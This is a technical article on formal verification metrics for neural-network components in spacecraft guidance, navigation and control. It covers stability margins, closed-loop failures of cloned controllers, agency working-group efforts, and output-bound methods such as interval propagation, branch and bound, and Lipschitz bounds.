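# Formal verification metrics for machine-learning components in space guidance, navigation and control

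## Space guidance, navigation and control, and what a verification metric is

Guidance, navigation and control (GNC) comprises the onboard functions that choose a spacecraft's path, estimate where it is, and command its actuators, such as thrusters and reaction wheels. Engineers have traditionally based these functions on mathematical models of the vehicle, but researchers have now built neural-network versions of several of them, using functions fitted to data. A verification metric for such a component is a computed number or set, with a stated guarantee, that an engineer can compare with a requirement. One example would be a proven upper limit on the touchdown speed of a lander that a neural network steers. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, lists metrics for performance and robustness among the open issues in putting machine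 learning on mission-critical spacecraft.

### A lander's descent

The European space standard *Satellite attitude and orbit control system (AOCS) requirements* (ECSS, 2013) defines guidance, navigation and control (GNC) as the functions that compute a vehicle's intended orbit and attitude (the direction it points), determine its actual orbit and attitude, and control both. According to the standard, engineers usually use the term GNC when a vehicle controls its own position in flight, and "attitude and orbit control" when the orbit is planned on the ground.

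A lander descending to the Moon has to do all of this at once. Its navigation function starts from accelerometers and gyroscopes, whose small errors add up, and corrects the drift by matching camera images of the ground against a map (terrain-relative navigation). This gives an estimate of the lander's state (position, velocity, attitude and remaining mass). Guidance uses that estimate to compute the thrust that would bring the lander to the landing site with little fuel. If a hazard detector finds a boulder field there, guidance has to pick another site. Control turns the demanded thrust and attitude into throttle settings and thruster firings. The sensors then measure the resulting motion, and the cycle repeats many times before touchdown. The closed loop is the controller, vehicle dynamics, sensors and actuators, analysed together.

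All this happens on board because ground controllers cannot respond in time. Casasco attributes this to short timescales, communication delays and gaps, and a surface or atmosphere that is not fully known in advance.

*Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach to guidance, in which engineers compute an optimal path on the ground, upload it, and leave the onboard controller to correct any deviation. This works well, and missions have long relied on it, but it is slightly wasteful because a vehicle that has drifted off its path may do better on a new path than by returning to the old one. The alternative is to solve the optimisation repeatedly in flight, but limited onboard computers and imperfectly reliable solvers have limited its use. ESA is still weighing the choice for its lunar lander Argonaut. According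 to Casasco, one of two parallel contracts favoured pre-computed trajectories and the other favoured complete re-optimisation on board.

### Where learned components enter

Image processing is the most natural use for a neural network. A camera-based navigation system must turn millions of pixels into a few numbers, such as the vehicle's position relative to a crater or another satellite, and nobody can write an exact formula for this conversion.

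In guidance, a neural network can replace the optimiser. Izzo and colleagues review guidance and control networks (G&CNETs), which map the current state directly to the optimal thrust command, without a reference path. Designers train them by behavioural cloning or reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, the network imitates a large set of optimal trajectories that a solver computed beforehand. In reinforcement learning, it controls simulated missions, and training adjusts it to increase its reward.

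Researchers experimented with attitude control early because it involves three degrees of freedom instead of six and is safer to test. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that points a sensor at a target while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network, which has since flown on a small satellite, issues attitude waypoints, and a conventional lower-level controller drives the reaction wheels.

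A network can also form part of the model that guidance or control relies on. Such a model may have to account for fuel sloshing in its tank, or for an asteroid's irregular gravity field, which is not known until the spacecraft arrives. Izzo and colleagues cite networks that represent the gravity of irregular bodies more precisely than the classical series expansions. Errors in such a network affect every command that depends on the model, even though the network issues no commands itself.

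Casasco recommends using machine learning only alongside existing methods, and only where it adds something to them. The component to verify will therefore often be a single learned block in an otherwise conventional loop.

### A neural network in symbols

Write $x$ for the list of input numbers and $u$ for the list of outputs. A network with $K$ hidden layers computes

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k) \ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K, \qquad u = W_{K+1} h_K + b_{K+1}.$$

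Each row of the matrix $W_k$ holds the weights of one neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias, from $b_k$. The ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, then replaces negative results with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, written together as $\theta$. The whole network is the function $u = N_\theta(x)$. After training, engineers normally freeze $\theta$, so the same input always gives the same output.

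These networks are small. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) use a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to land a simulated spacecraft on a comet. The network has seven inputs (three for position, three for velocity, one for mass) and four outputs (the throttle and three components of thrust direction), for a total of 2,500 weights and biases. Even with so few parameters, a person cannot tell which states produce a bad command by reading them.

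The difficulty comes from the ReLU. Each neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse. But 96 hidden neurons allow up to $2^{96}$ patterns, too many to check one by one, although many of them never occur. Some designers use smooth functions instead. Holt and colleagues chose sines for their cloned networks and softplus, a rounded ReLU, for the reinforcement-learned ones.

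### Verification, validation and the shortage of flights

NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification shows that a product complies with each of its requirements, which are the statements containing the word "shall". Validation shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. If a requirement reads "the lander shall touch down at no more than 2 m/s", verification shows that the lander meets that limit, while validation shows that a lander touching down at 2 m/s stays upright on real lunar soil. Metrics belong to verification, so even a perfect proof is of little use if the requirement is badly chosen.

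Both are harder in space. A car maker can test prototypes for years and retrain the perception system on whatever went wrong, and a test aircraft normally comes back for inspection, but a lander gets one descent and nobody will repair it afterwards. There is also little real data to learn from. Neuhalfen, Grzymisch and Sánchez-Gestido (2025) point out in *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* that suitable images from orbit are scarce, often proprietary, and seldom come with an accurate record of where the camera was. Engineers instead use rendered images or photographs of scale models under calibrated lamps, neither of which looks quite like real images taken in space.

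Hobbs and colleagues call the result a "trust gap", in which operators do not trust autonomous systems that lack testing, and untrusted systems get few chances to be tested. In their own campaign, they ran thousands of simulations with simple physics before flight, but only ten tests with the network on the flight processor and eight that added attitude-control hardware. The ten processor tests exposed a mistake in the waypoint calculation and a command rate so high that the spacecraft had no time to settle between manoeuvres. A test that only replays recorded sensor data through the software could easily miss the second fault, because the commands never move the vehicle in a replay.

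### The four parts of a verification metric

An engineer can use a number for verification only if they know what it measures (the network, the control loop or a dataset), which property it concerns, which model of the world the calculation assumed, and what kind of guarantee it provides. A property is a precise statement about inputs, outputs or trajectories. The guarantee may be a proof for all cases, a probability, or only an observation of the cases tested.

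Aircraft collision avoidance provides some of the clearest examples. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on, and one proposed version compresses its huge lookup table into 45 ReLU networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) contrasts checks on a single network with an analysis of the aircraft in flight. The table lists both alongside two measures from the comet landing.

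| Measure | Object | Property | Assumed model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average command error of a cloned network | Network, on held-out data | Commands match the optimal ones | New states resemble the training trajectories | Observed |
| Turn check for ACAS Xu | Network | An intruder ahead and closing always triggers a turn advisory | A range of inputs, no aircraft dynamics | Proved for all inputs in the range |
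| Backward search from collisions in ACAS Xu | Loop | Aircraft at the same height never come within 500 ft | Perfect sensors, instant turns, an intruder flying straight, rounded inputs | Proof for the rounded system, or a counterexample |
| 200 simulated comet landings | Loop | The vehicle reaches its target position and velocity | A gravity model and chosen error ranges | Observed |

An extra assumption can change the kind of guarantee a result provides. Holt and colleagues report that their network, trained by reinforcement learning, reached the comet in all 200 runs with disturbed starting states, which is an observation about those runs. The successes also imply, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 1.5%, but only if the runs are independent draws from the conditions that the real mission will meet.

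Some familiar numbers, such as training reward, are not verification metrics. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training reward that settles at around 9 to 10, and warns against reading it as a landing success rate. The reward reflects the training conditions and the scoring rule. Evidence of robustness has to come from tests of the finished, fixed policy under specified disturbances.

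### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if everything it reports as proved holds under the assumed model. It is complete if it can find a proof whenever the property holds and a counterexample whenever it does not. Completeness may require a lot of computing time.

A lander whose true worst touchdown speed is 1.6 m/s meets the 2 m/s limit from the earlier example. Ten thousand simulated descents might produce a maximum of 1.5 m/s, which is reassuring but cannot rule out a worse case that nobody simulated. A sound bound is a value that the true speed cannot exceed, so a sound bound of 1.9 m/s proves the requirement. A bound of 2.3 m/s is also sound, but it is too loose to show that the lander meets the limit. Much of the research effort goes into shrinking the gap between the bound and the true worst case.

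Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid before feeding it to the networks, which leaves a finite number of cases to run. They prove the method complete in the sense that, as the grid gets finer, it eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. A collision is evidence against the real networks under the assumed flight model, but a safety proof covers only an aircraft that also rounds its inputs.

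Hobbs and colleagues doubt that formal methods are ready for complex spacecraft control, because existing methods handle only small state spaces and short time horizons. A proof usually requires a simpler model than a simulation does, so an engineer has to judge whether a proof about the simple model is more useful than simulations of the detailed one.

### An accurate network in an unsafe loop

The most tempting mistake is to measure the network and draw a conclusion about the spacecraft. The comet landing by Holt and colleagues shows how badly this can go. They generated 240,000 optimal trajectories to comet 67P, sampled each at 100 points, and trained a network to copy the commands. Training minimised the error

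$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\alpha_{N}, \alpha^*) + 1 - \cos\varphi,$$

where $\alpha_N$ is the network's throttle, $\alpha^*$ the optimal throttle, MSE the mean squared difference, and $\varphi$ the angle between the network's thrust direction and the optimal one. (*Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024) uses the same formula for an asteroid landing.) The formula compares commands at states on optimal trajectories. It contains nothing about where the commands take the vehicle.

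In undisturbed flight, the copy brought the spacecraft to 102 m from its target after about 15 hours, with a final mass within 0.02% of the reference solution's. The team then added navigation errors of up to 5 m in each position coordinate and 0.1 m/s in each velocity coordinate, renewed every five minutes. With these errors, none of the copy's 200 runs reached the target, while the network trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 74.5% of its runs.

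It is unclear which tolerance the percentages are based on, because the paper lists a position tolerance of 5 m, which even the undisturbed cloned flight would fail. This is unlikely to explain the contrast, since the same cloned network scored 100% when the errors affected thrust instead of navigation. Holt and colleagues report that the navigation errors drove the vehicle far outside the trajectories in the training set. A low training error does not show how well the network will perform there. The reinforcement-learned network was trained with random starting states and random actions, so its training covered more of the states that a disturbed vehicle visits.

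*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some problems, a copied policy's error when it controls the system exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and stable. The result covers a broad class of simple, smooth policies. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that such problems exist, but a particular landing may not be one of them. The paper also shows that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out this exponential growth.

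Proofs about the network alone have the same limit. Researchers had already shown that prototype ACAS Xu networks satisfy sensible properties, such as advising a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. Bak and Tran still found collisions once they included the motion of the aircraft, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that never turned. Closed-loop analysis can also prove safety. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used it to verify that two simplified systems inspired by the same family were safe.

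## Why stability margins and design review do not carry over to neural networks

Spacecraft engineers have long accepted controllers on the basis of stability margins, design reviews and simulation campaigns. A stability margin is how much gain, phase or delay error a closed loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. When the loop contains a neural network, the margins describe only small deviations from one operating point, and a reviewer can no longer trace a requirement to the part of the design that meets it.

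### Gain, phase and delay margins

A simple attitude controller measures the pointing error and commands a torque proportional to it. The ratio of torque to error is the gain. In flight, the effective gain will differ from the design value, for example because a thruster is weaker than expected or the spacecraft has become lighter as it burned fuel. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can change before the control loop becomes unstable. Engineers express it in decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor), so a factor of two is about 6 dB. If the vehicle is unstable without control, the gain also has a lower limit, because a controller that is too weak cannot stabilize it.

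Sensors, filters and actuators respond late. If the pointing error oscillates, the correction lags behind it by part of a cycle, and with enough lag the correction pushes the vehicle further in the direction it is already moving. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can have before it becomes unstable, measured at the crossover frequency, where a signal travels around the loop and returns at its original amplitude. The delay margin is the same tolerance in seconds. For a loop with a single crossover frequency $\omega_c$ and a phase margin $\varphi$ in radians, it is $\varphi/\omega_c$.

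Spacecraft projects commonly require at least 6 dB of gain margin and 30 degrees of phase margin, although the figures vary. The delay margin has no customary figure, but it has to exceed the combined delays of the sensors, computer and actuators, with some room to spare.

All three margins assume that the loop is linear, meaning that twice the error produces twice the response, and that its properties do not change with time. No real spacecraft behaves exactly like this, so engineers linearise the equations by picking an operating point, such as steady pointing at the Earth, and using the best linear approximation at that point. For a launcher, whose mass changes quickly, they repeat the calculation at many points along the flight. This works well for conventional controllers, which are usually linear apart from a few known limits.

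### A loop with good margins that still diverges

The problem already appears in a loop with one state and a network of two hidden neurons. The state $x$ behaves a little like the tilt of a rocket balancing on its engine, in that it grows if nobody corrects it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad u = -2\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 1\big).$$

Without control ($u = 0$), $x$ doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The network's ReLUs produce a command of $-2x$ when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$. Outside that range the command is constant, at $-2$ for larger $x$ and $+2$ for smaller $x$.

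Near the origin the loop is therefore $dx/dt = x - 2x = -x$, and any small deviation dies away. The margins follow in a few lines:

- **Gain.** If the network's output reaches the plant multiplied by a factor $k$, the loop becomes $dx/dt = (1-2k)x$. This is stable for any $k$ above one half, so the loop tolerates a halving of its gain (6 dB). The linear model sets no upper limit.
- **Phase.** A sine wave of frequency $\omega$ comes back around the loop multiplied by $2/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$. This factor equals 1 at $\omega = \sqrt{3}$ radians per second, where the phase is $-120$ degrees. Instability sets in at $-180$ degrees, so the phase margin is 60 degrees.
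- **Delay.** Sixty degrees is $\pi/3$ radians, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a delay margin of about 0.6 seconds.

This loop meets the customary requirements, with twice the usual phase margin. But when $x$ exceeds 1, the command cannot grow further and the loop becomes $dx/dt = x - 2$. Starting from $x = 1.9$, the state falls slowly at first, reaches 1 after 2.3 seconds and then settles to zero. Starting from $x = 2.1$, it rises to almost 17 after five seconds. The region of attraction (the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target) is exactly $|x| < 2$, which cannot be inferred from the three margins.

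Replacing each 1 in the network's formula with a positive constant $c$ leaves the slope at the origin unchanged, so all three margins stay the same, at 6 dB, 60 degrees and 0.6 seconds. However, the region of attraction becomes $|x| < 2c$. With $c = 0.1$, the loop diverges from any initial state with $|x| > 0.2$.

The margins can be misleading even for the errors they are supposed to cover. If the actuator in the original loop loses a quarter of its strength, the gain is still well above the limit of one half, but the largest available correction falls from 2 to 1.5 and the region of attraction shrinks to $|x| < 1.5$. The loop can then no longer recover from a start at 1.8, as it could at full strength.

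Stability margins have never been sufficient on their own, even for a conventional control loop, because every thruster and reaction wheel has a maximum output and a linear controller can fail when its actuator saturates. But in a conventional design, that limit is a labelled block in the diagram, and the engineer knows its value. Training can leave a similar flat region, where the command stops responding to the input, anywhere in a neural network's input space. It can also leave a region where the command has the wrong sign, and nobody will have put either one there deliberately.

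### What linearisation still provides

The margins at the origin are still correct near the origin, and engineers can calculate them for much larger networks. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for guidance and control networks. They start from an equilibrium, a state where the vehicle stays put if the network controls it. A small deviation $\delta x$ from this state follows

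$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = (A_s + A_N)\,\delta x,$$

where the matrix $A_s$ describes how the vehicle responds on its own and $A_N$ describes the network's reaction, passed through the actuators. Calculating $A_N$ requires the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which the software used for training can already produce. If every eigenvalue of $A_s + A_N$ has a negative real part, small deviations die away.

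A delay of $\tau$ seconds in the feedback changes the equation for the eigenvalues $\lambda$ to

$$\det\!\left(A_s + A_N e^{-\lambda\tau} - \lambda I\right) = 0.$$

The delay margin is the smallest $\tau$ at which a solution $\lambda$ reaches the imaginary axis, where oscillations stop decaying. In the one-state loop, $A_s = 1$ and $A_N = -2$, so the equation is $1 - 2e^{-\lambda\tau} - \lambda = 0$. With no delay, its solution is $\lambda = -1$. A solution first reaches the imaginary axis at a delay of 0.6 seconds, which matches the value from the phase margin.

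Izzo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. They trained 27 networks, with one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons, to copy optimal manoeuvres that end in a hover. All 27 were stable near the hover, but the three with a single hidden layer tolerated between 0.134 and 0.140 seconds of delay, while the deeper ones tolerated only 0.022 to 0.091 seconds. A controller that updates 50 times a second takes 0.02 seconds per cycle, which would use up nearly all of the smallest margin.

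The single-layer networks also reproduced the optimal commands by far the least accurately, with average errors about three to five times those of most deeper networks. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant giving up much of the tolerance to delay. Among the deeper networks, the team found no clear relation between architecture and margins. An engineer has to calculate the margins for each trained network, and again after retraining, because training is partly random and can produce a different controller from the same data.

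The calculation needs a true equilibrium and a smooth network. In the training data, each optimal trajectory reaches the target with a different command, so the team replaced all of these commands with the one for a steady hover. The trained networks still hovered slightly off target, so the team shifted the coordinates to compensate. The team also chose softplus instead of ReLU for the hidden layers to avoid kinks. If an equilibrium falls on a kink, the slope differs on each side, and the loop may be stable on one side and unstable on the other. The one-state network has kinks at $x = \pm 1$, away from its equilibrium.

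A bigger limitation is that a descending lander is not at an equilibrium. With a conventional tracking controller, engineers can check whether deviations from the reference path die out. A guidance network has no reference path. After a gust or a navigation error, it flies a new path to the target, and the distance between the new path and the old one may grow even when the network is working correctly. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the stability analysis used for tracking controllers does not transfer to these networks, and propose expanding the whole flight path in a Taylor series instead.

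### Losing the link between requirement and design

Design review depends on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the part of the design that satisfies it. If a spacecraft must never turn faster than 0.5 degrees per second, a reviewer of conventional software can find the line that limits the commanded rate, confirm the limit is 0.5 or less, and check that nothing later in the program overrides it. If a test fails, the team can follow the requirement to the same code to look for the fault.

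A network's individual weights have no such link to requirements. In the one-state example, multiplying the input weights and biases of both hidden neurons by ten and dividing their output weights by ten changes six numbers but leaves the command the same for every $x$. A requirement such as "the loop shall recover from 1.5" therefore applies to the whole function, not to any particular weight. A reviewer can work out the function by hand for the two-neuron network, but not for the comet-landing network, which has 2,500 parameters. Izzo and colleagues remark that even the written-out formula of a network with one hidden layer gives little insight into how it controls the vehicle.

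Reviewers can still confirm some requirements by inspection, because designers can build them into the structure of a network. The quadcopter networks, for example, end in a tanh function, whose output always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so after rescaling they cannot command more thrust than the motors can deliver. Inspection is not enough to confirm a limit on touchdown speed, which depends on what the vehicle does over many successive commands.

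Guidance that solves an optimisation problem on board is also complicated and nonlinear, but it keeps the link between requirements and design. An ESA activity completed in 2024, which Casasco summarises, produced guidelines for verifying such software. The designer translates each high-level requirement into either a constraint or a term in the cost function (the quantity the solver minimises). For example, a minimum approach angle becomes a constraint on the planned path. Most of the remaining work is to show that the solver meets its specification, and this task looks much the same from one mission to the next.

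The team first formally reviewed the algorithm and its mathematics, which produced new requirements for the solver. They then enforced these requirements through review, executable specifications and formal proof. The evidence so far is modest because they used Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C programs, only on a toy optimisation problem, and relied on simulations and processor tests for the larger benchmarks. A correct solver also guarantees only that the planned path satisfies the constraints, and the vehicle may not follow that path exactly.

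A network trained to imitate this kind of optimiser contains no constraint that a reviewer can inspect. Every trajectory in the training set may respect the minimum approach angle, but the network has learned only to produce similar commands.

### The search for replacement metrics

ESA, NASA, the French and German space agencies and two French research institutions have been looking for replacements for stability margins since before learned controllers were close to flight. *Looking to the Future* (2024), by the Inter-Agency GNC Verification and Validation Working Group, states that gain and phase margins "do not hold for multivariable, uncertain, online, adaptable systems" and that no standard metrics exist from which to write requirements for such systems.

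The first statement is mainly about controllers that change in flight, so it does not automatically apply to a network with frozen weights. As the one-state loop shows, though, a frozen network can still make the margins uninformative away from the operating point. The group asks space agencies to document where classical metrics stop being valid, using counter-examples if necessary, and to propose alternatives alongside them. It names six candidates from current research:

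- robust regions of attraction, which hold for every vehicle within a stated range of uncertainty;
- reachability, which determines all the states the loop can arrive at;
- control barrier functions, which restrict commands so that the vehicle stays within a safe set;
- set invariance, which identifies states that the loop never leaves once it is among them;
- contraction, which tests whether neighbouring trajectories converge;
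- online monitors, which check the system during flight.

The group says these metrics "hold promise" but does not recommend any of them as a standard or suggest what values a mission should require. For the one-state loop, the region of attraction would reveal the problem, but someone would still have to decide whether $|x| < 2$ is large enough for the disturbances expected during the mission.

*V&V Challenges for Modern GNC Systems* (Girouart, Casasco et al., 2024) lists methods from robust control theory that could extend classical analysis to nonlinear systems. It also reports that industry still uses conventional tools while researchers develop newer ones. To narrow this gap, NASA and The Aerospace Corporation have prepared a benchmark based on pointing a space observatory precisely. A complete solution must include verification as well as a controller.

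ESA had already paid for some early trials. In July 2020 it invited bids for *Artificial Intelligence Techniques for GNC Design, Implementation and Verification* (2020), priced between €200,000 and €500,000, and three separate teams carried out studies under that title. On the project page, ESA explains that typical AI techniques do not meet the reliability standards for safety-critical space systems, and lists reproducibility and guaranteed convergence among the shortcomings. ESA set a target of technology readiness level 3 out of 9, an experimental proof of concept, so it was not expecting a qualified method.

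City, University of London led the study most focused on verification, working with the French civil aviation university ENAC, the French software company Numalis and the Portuguese company Spin.Works. The team worked on explainability, robustness and formal verification, using a simulated Mars landing for the controllers and artificial images of craters for the perception networks (Zenati, 2023, *Executive Summary Report*).

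The Portuguese company Deimos led the second study, with the research institute INESC-ID, Lund University and the British company Technology for Aerospace Control. They chose the landing of a reusable rocket stage as their benchmark and divided it into eight case studies, mostly about designing learned controllers and estimators. The AI4GNC Consortium's *Executive Summary Report* (2022) argues that random simulations alone cannot cover a network, because a small change in input can completely change the output and the true probabilities of the flight conditions are usually unknown. When the team scored machine-learning methods, performance counted for 30% and explainability for 20%, but verifiability was not a separate criterion.

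The Spanish company SENER led the third study, on landing a spacecraft under a steerable parachute. Hewing's (2023) summary report, which has the same title as the tender, describes three lines of work: automatic tuning and worst-case search, guidance that allows for uncertainty, and the use of flight or simulation data to improve vehicle models. None of these centres on a neural network as the controller, so the study is more relevant to testing and modelling a GNC system than to certifying a network inside one.

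The working group met again at a workshop in Toulouse in July 2025. The call for contributions, which Girouart and colleagues had presented, listed eight topics, including mission experience, benchmarks, and methods from other safety-critical industries, but none specifically on machine learning. The host university, ISAE-SUPAERO (2025), reports more than 150 participants, keynotes on orbital rendezvous and engineering practice, and a satellite benchmark for teaching control, but does not mention any agreement on metrics.

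ESA was still cautious in May 2026. Casasco calls verifiability a hard problem and expects the breakthroughs to come from cars and civil aviation, with space following. He notes that nobody has yet shown that the proposed methods scale to larger problems. In the short term, he wants tools for verifying learned components and changes to industry's verification process to accommodate them. He also recommends an experiment in orbit, which he thinks matters more for adopting machine learning than for adopting other technologies.

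## Bounds on a network's output and its local robustness

One possible replacement for stability margins is a proven bound on a network's output over a stated range of inputs, such as the largest torque the network can command while the pointing error is below one degree. The local robustness radius, a closely related metric, is the largest input perturbation around a given point for which the output provably stays acceptable. Both metrics describe only the network, so engineers can calculate them without a model of the vehicle, and the software for doing so is comparatively mature.

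### Output range and local robustness radius

Let $X$ be a set of inputs, usually a box that gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit. The output-range problem is to find the smallest and largest values that each output of the network $N_\theta$ takes over $X$. Often the engineer already has a limit for an output and only needs to know whether any input in $X$ produces an output that violates it.

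Such a bound can occasionally prove something about the whole loop. In the one-state loop from the previous section, knowing that the command never falls below $-2$ proves that the loop cannot recover once $x$ exceeds 2. The bound does not prove that the loop recovers from smaller deviations, because recovery also depends on the commands having the right sign.

The local robustness radius at an input $x_0$ is

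$$r(x_0) = \text{the largest } \varepsilon \text{ such that } N_\theta(x) \text{ is acceptable whenever } \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon.$$

For a classifier, "acceptable" normally means that the highest-scoring class stays the same. For a network that outputs a command, the engineer must choose a tolerance $\tau$ and require $|N_\theta(x) - N_\theta(x_0)| \le \tau$. In the one-state loop, the command near $x_0 = 0.5$ is $-2x$, so a tolerance of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.2.

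The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is usually the largest change in any single input, which makes the region around $x_0$ a box. Engineers can find the radius by testing whether the property holds for different values of $\varepsilon$. If a tool proves the property for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and finds a counterexample for $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the radius lies between them, and the next test is $0.015$. Inputs in different units need rescaling first, or an error of one metre would count the same as an error of one metre per second.

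### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation passes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. To get the lower limit of a neuron's weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit. For the upper limit, it swaps the two input limits. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both limits of the sum gives the range of the neuron's output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

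A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the weakness of this method:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2,$$

with $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1. Both weighted sums lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged. The largest possible $y$ is then $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$ and the smallest is $-0.4$.

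The true range is half as wide. Both neurons are always on, so $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. It allows $h_1 = 1.2$ and $h_2 = 0.8$ together, but the first requires $x_1 = 1.1$ and the second requires $x_1 = 0.9$. Each further layer can add slack of this kind. Interval propagation is sound but not complete, and here it would fail to prove that $|y| \le 0.3$, although this is true.

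### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation avoids much of this slack by keeping a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs instead of two numbers. A neuron that is always on passes its formula along unchanged. In the example, the two formulas are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so the $x_1$ terms cancel in the subtraction and the method finds the exact range.

A neuron that could be either on or off needs an approximation. If its weighted sum $z$ lies between a negative limit $\underline{z}$ and a positive limit $\overline{z}$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

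$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{\overline{z}\,(z - \underline{z})}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Moving the input box so that $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2 puts both neurons in this position, with sums between $-0.1$ and 0.3. The upper line becomes $0.75(z + 0.1)$. Using it for $h_1$, and the lower line with $\alpha = 0.75$ for $h_2$, gives

$$y \;\le\; 0.75(x_1 + x_2 + 0.1) - 0.75(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; 1.5x_2 + 0.075 \;\le\; 0.225.$$

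The true maximum is 0.2, and interval propagation gives 0.3. The choice of $\alpha$ matters, because $\alpha = 0$ would also give 0.3.

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If the first neuron is off, $h_1$ is zero and $y$ cannot be positive. If it is on, $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, and since $h_2$ is at least $x_1 - x_2$, $y$ is at most $2x_2$, which is at most 0.2. One split was enough here, but in a larger network the algorithm discards any case whose bound already meets the requirement and keeps splitting the others.

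The best-known tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a general engine for bounding nonlinear functions, including ones that combine a network with the equations of a control problem. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts to tighten the bound, and the β to the method that feeds the splits back into the bounds. An engineer gives the tool the function, a box of inputs, a proposed set of outputs and a time limit, and it returns "true", "false" or "unknown" (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

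For ReLU networks, splitting on every uncertain neuron eventually leaves only linear problems, so branch and bound is complete if those problems are solved exactly and time is unlimited. With a time limit, the verifier may return "unknown".

### Exact solvers

Mixed-integer programming turns the on-off decision into a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. For each uncertain neuron, the solver gets the constraints

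$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \overline{z}\,a, \qquad h \le z - \underline{z}\,(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$, the constraints force $h = z$, and with $a = 0$, they force $h = 0$. Everything else in the network is already linear, so a standard optimiser can search for the true maximum. Allowing $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the constraints back into a linear relaxation.

Marabou instead uses satisfiability solving. As the *Marabou Tutorial* explains, the user asks for an input in the allowed region that breaks the property. If such an input exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample ("SAT"). If the solver shows that none exists ("UNSAT"), the property holds.

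Exact methods are slow in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that shows why. It starts from a 3-SAT formula, a logical statement whose clauses each contain three terms, and builds a network with one hidden layer. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Some hidden neurons evaluate the clauses, and the others detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Finding an input that breaks the property then amounts to finding values that make the formula true. This problem is NP-hard, so exact verification of ReLU networks is too, and no known algorithm solves every case of either in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Still, four tools solved all 100 instances in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

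### Lipschitz bounds

The methods above work on one region at a time. A Lipschitz bound applies everywhere, because it limits how fast the output can change. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network if

$$\|N_\theta(x) - N_\theta(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so we can get a valid Lipschitz constant $L$ by multiplying the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the two-neuron example, each layer stretches a vector by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. The output is zero at the centre of the box, and the corners are about 0.14 from the centre, so $|y|$ is at most about 0.28.

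For a network that outputs a command, $\tau / L$ is a guaranteed minimum robustness radius at every input, in Euclidean distance. This bound takes almost no computation but is often very pessimistic. For the network in the one-state loop, the product is 4, although the command never changes faster than 2 per unit of $x$. Rescaling one hidden neuron, as in the previous section, raises the product to about 20 without changing the command.

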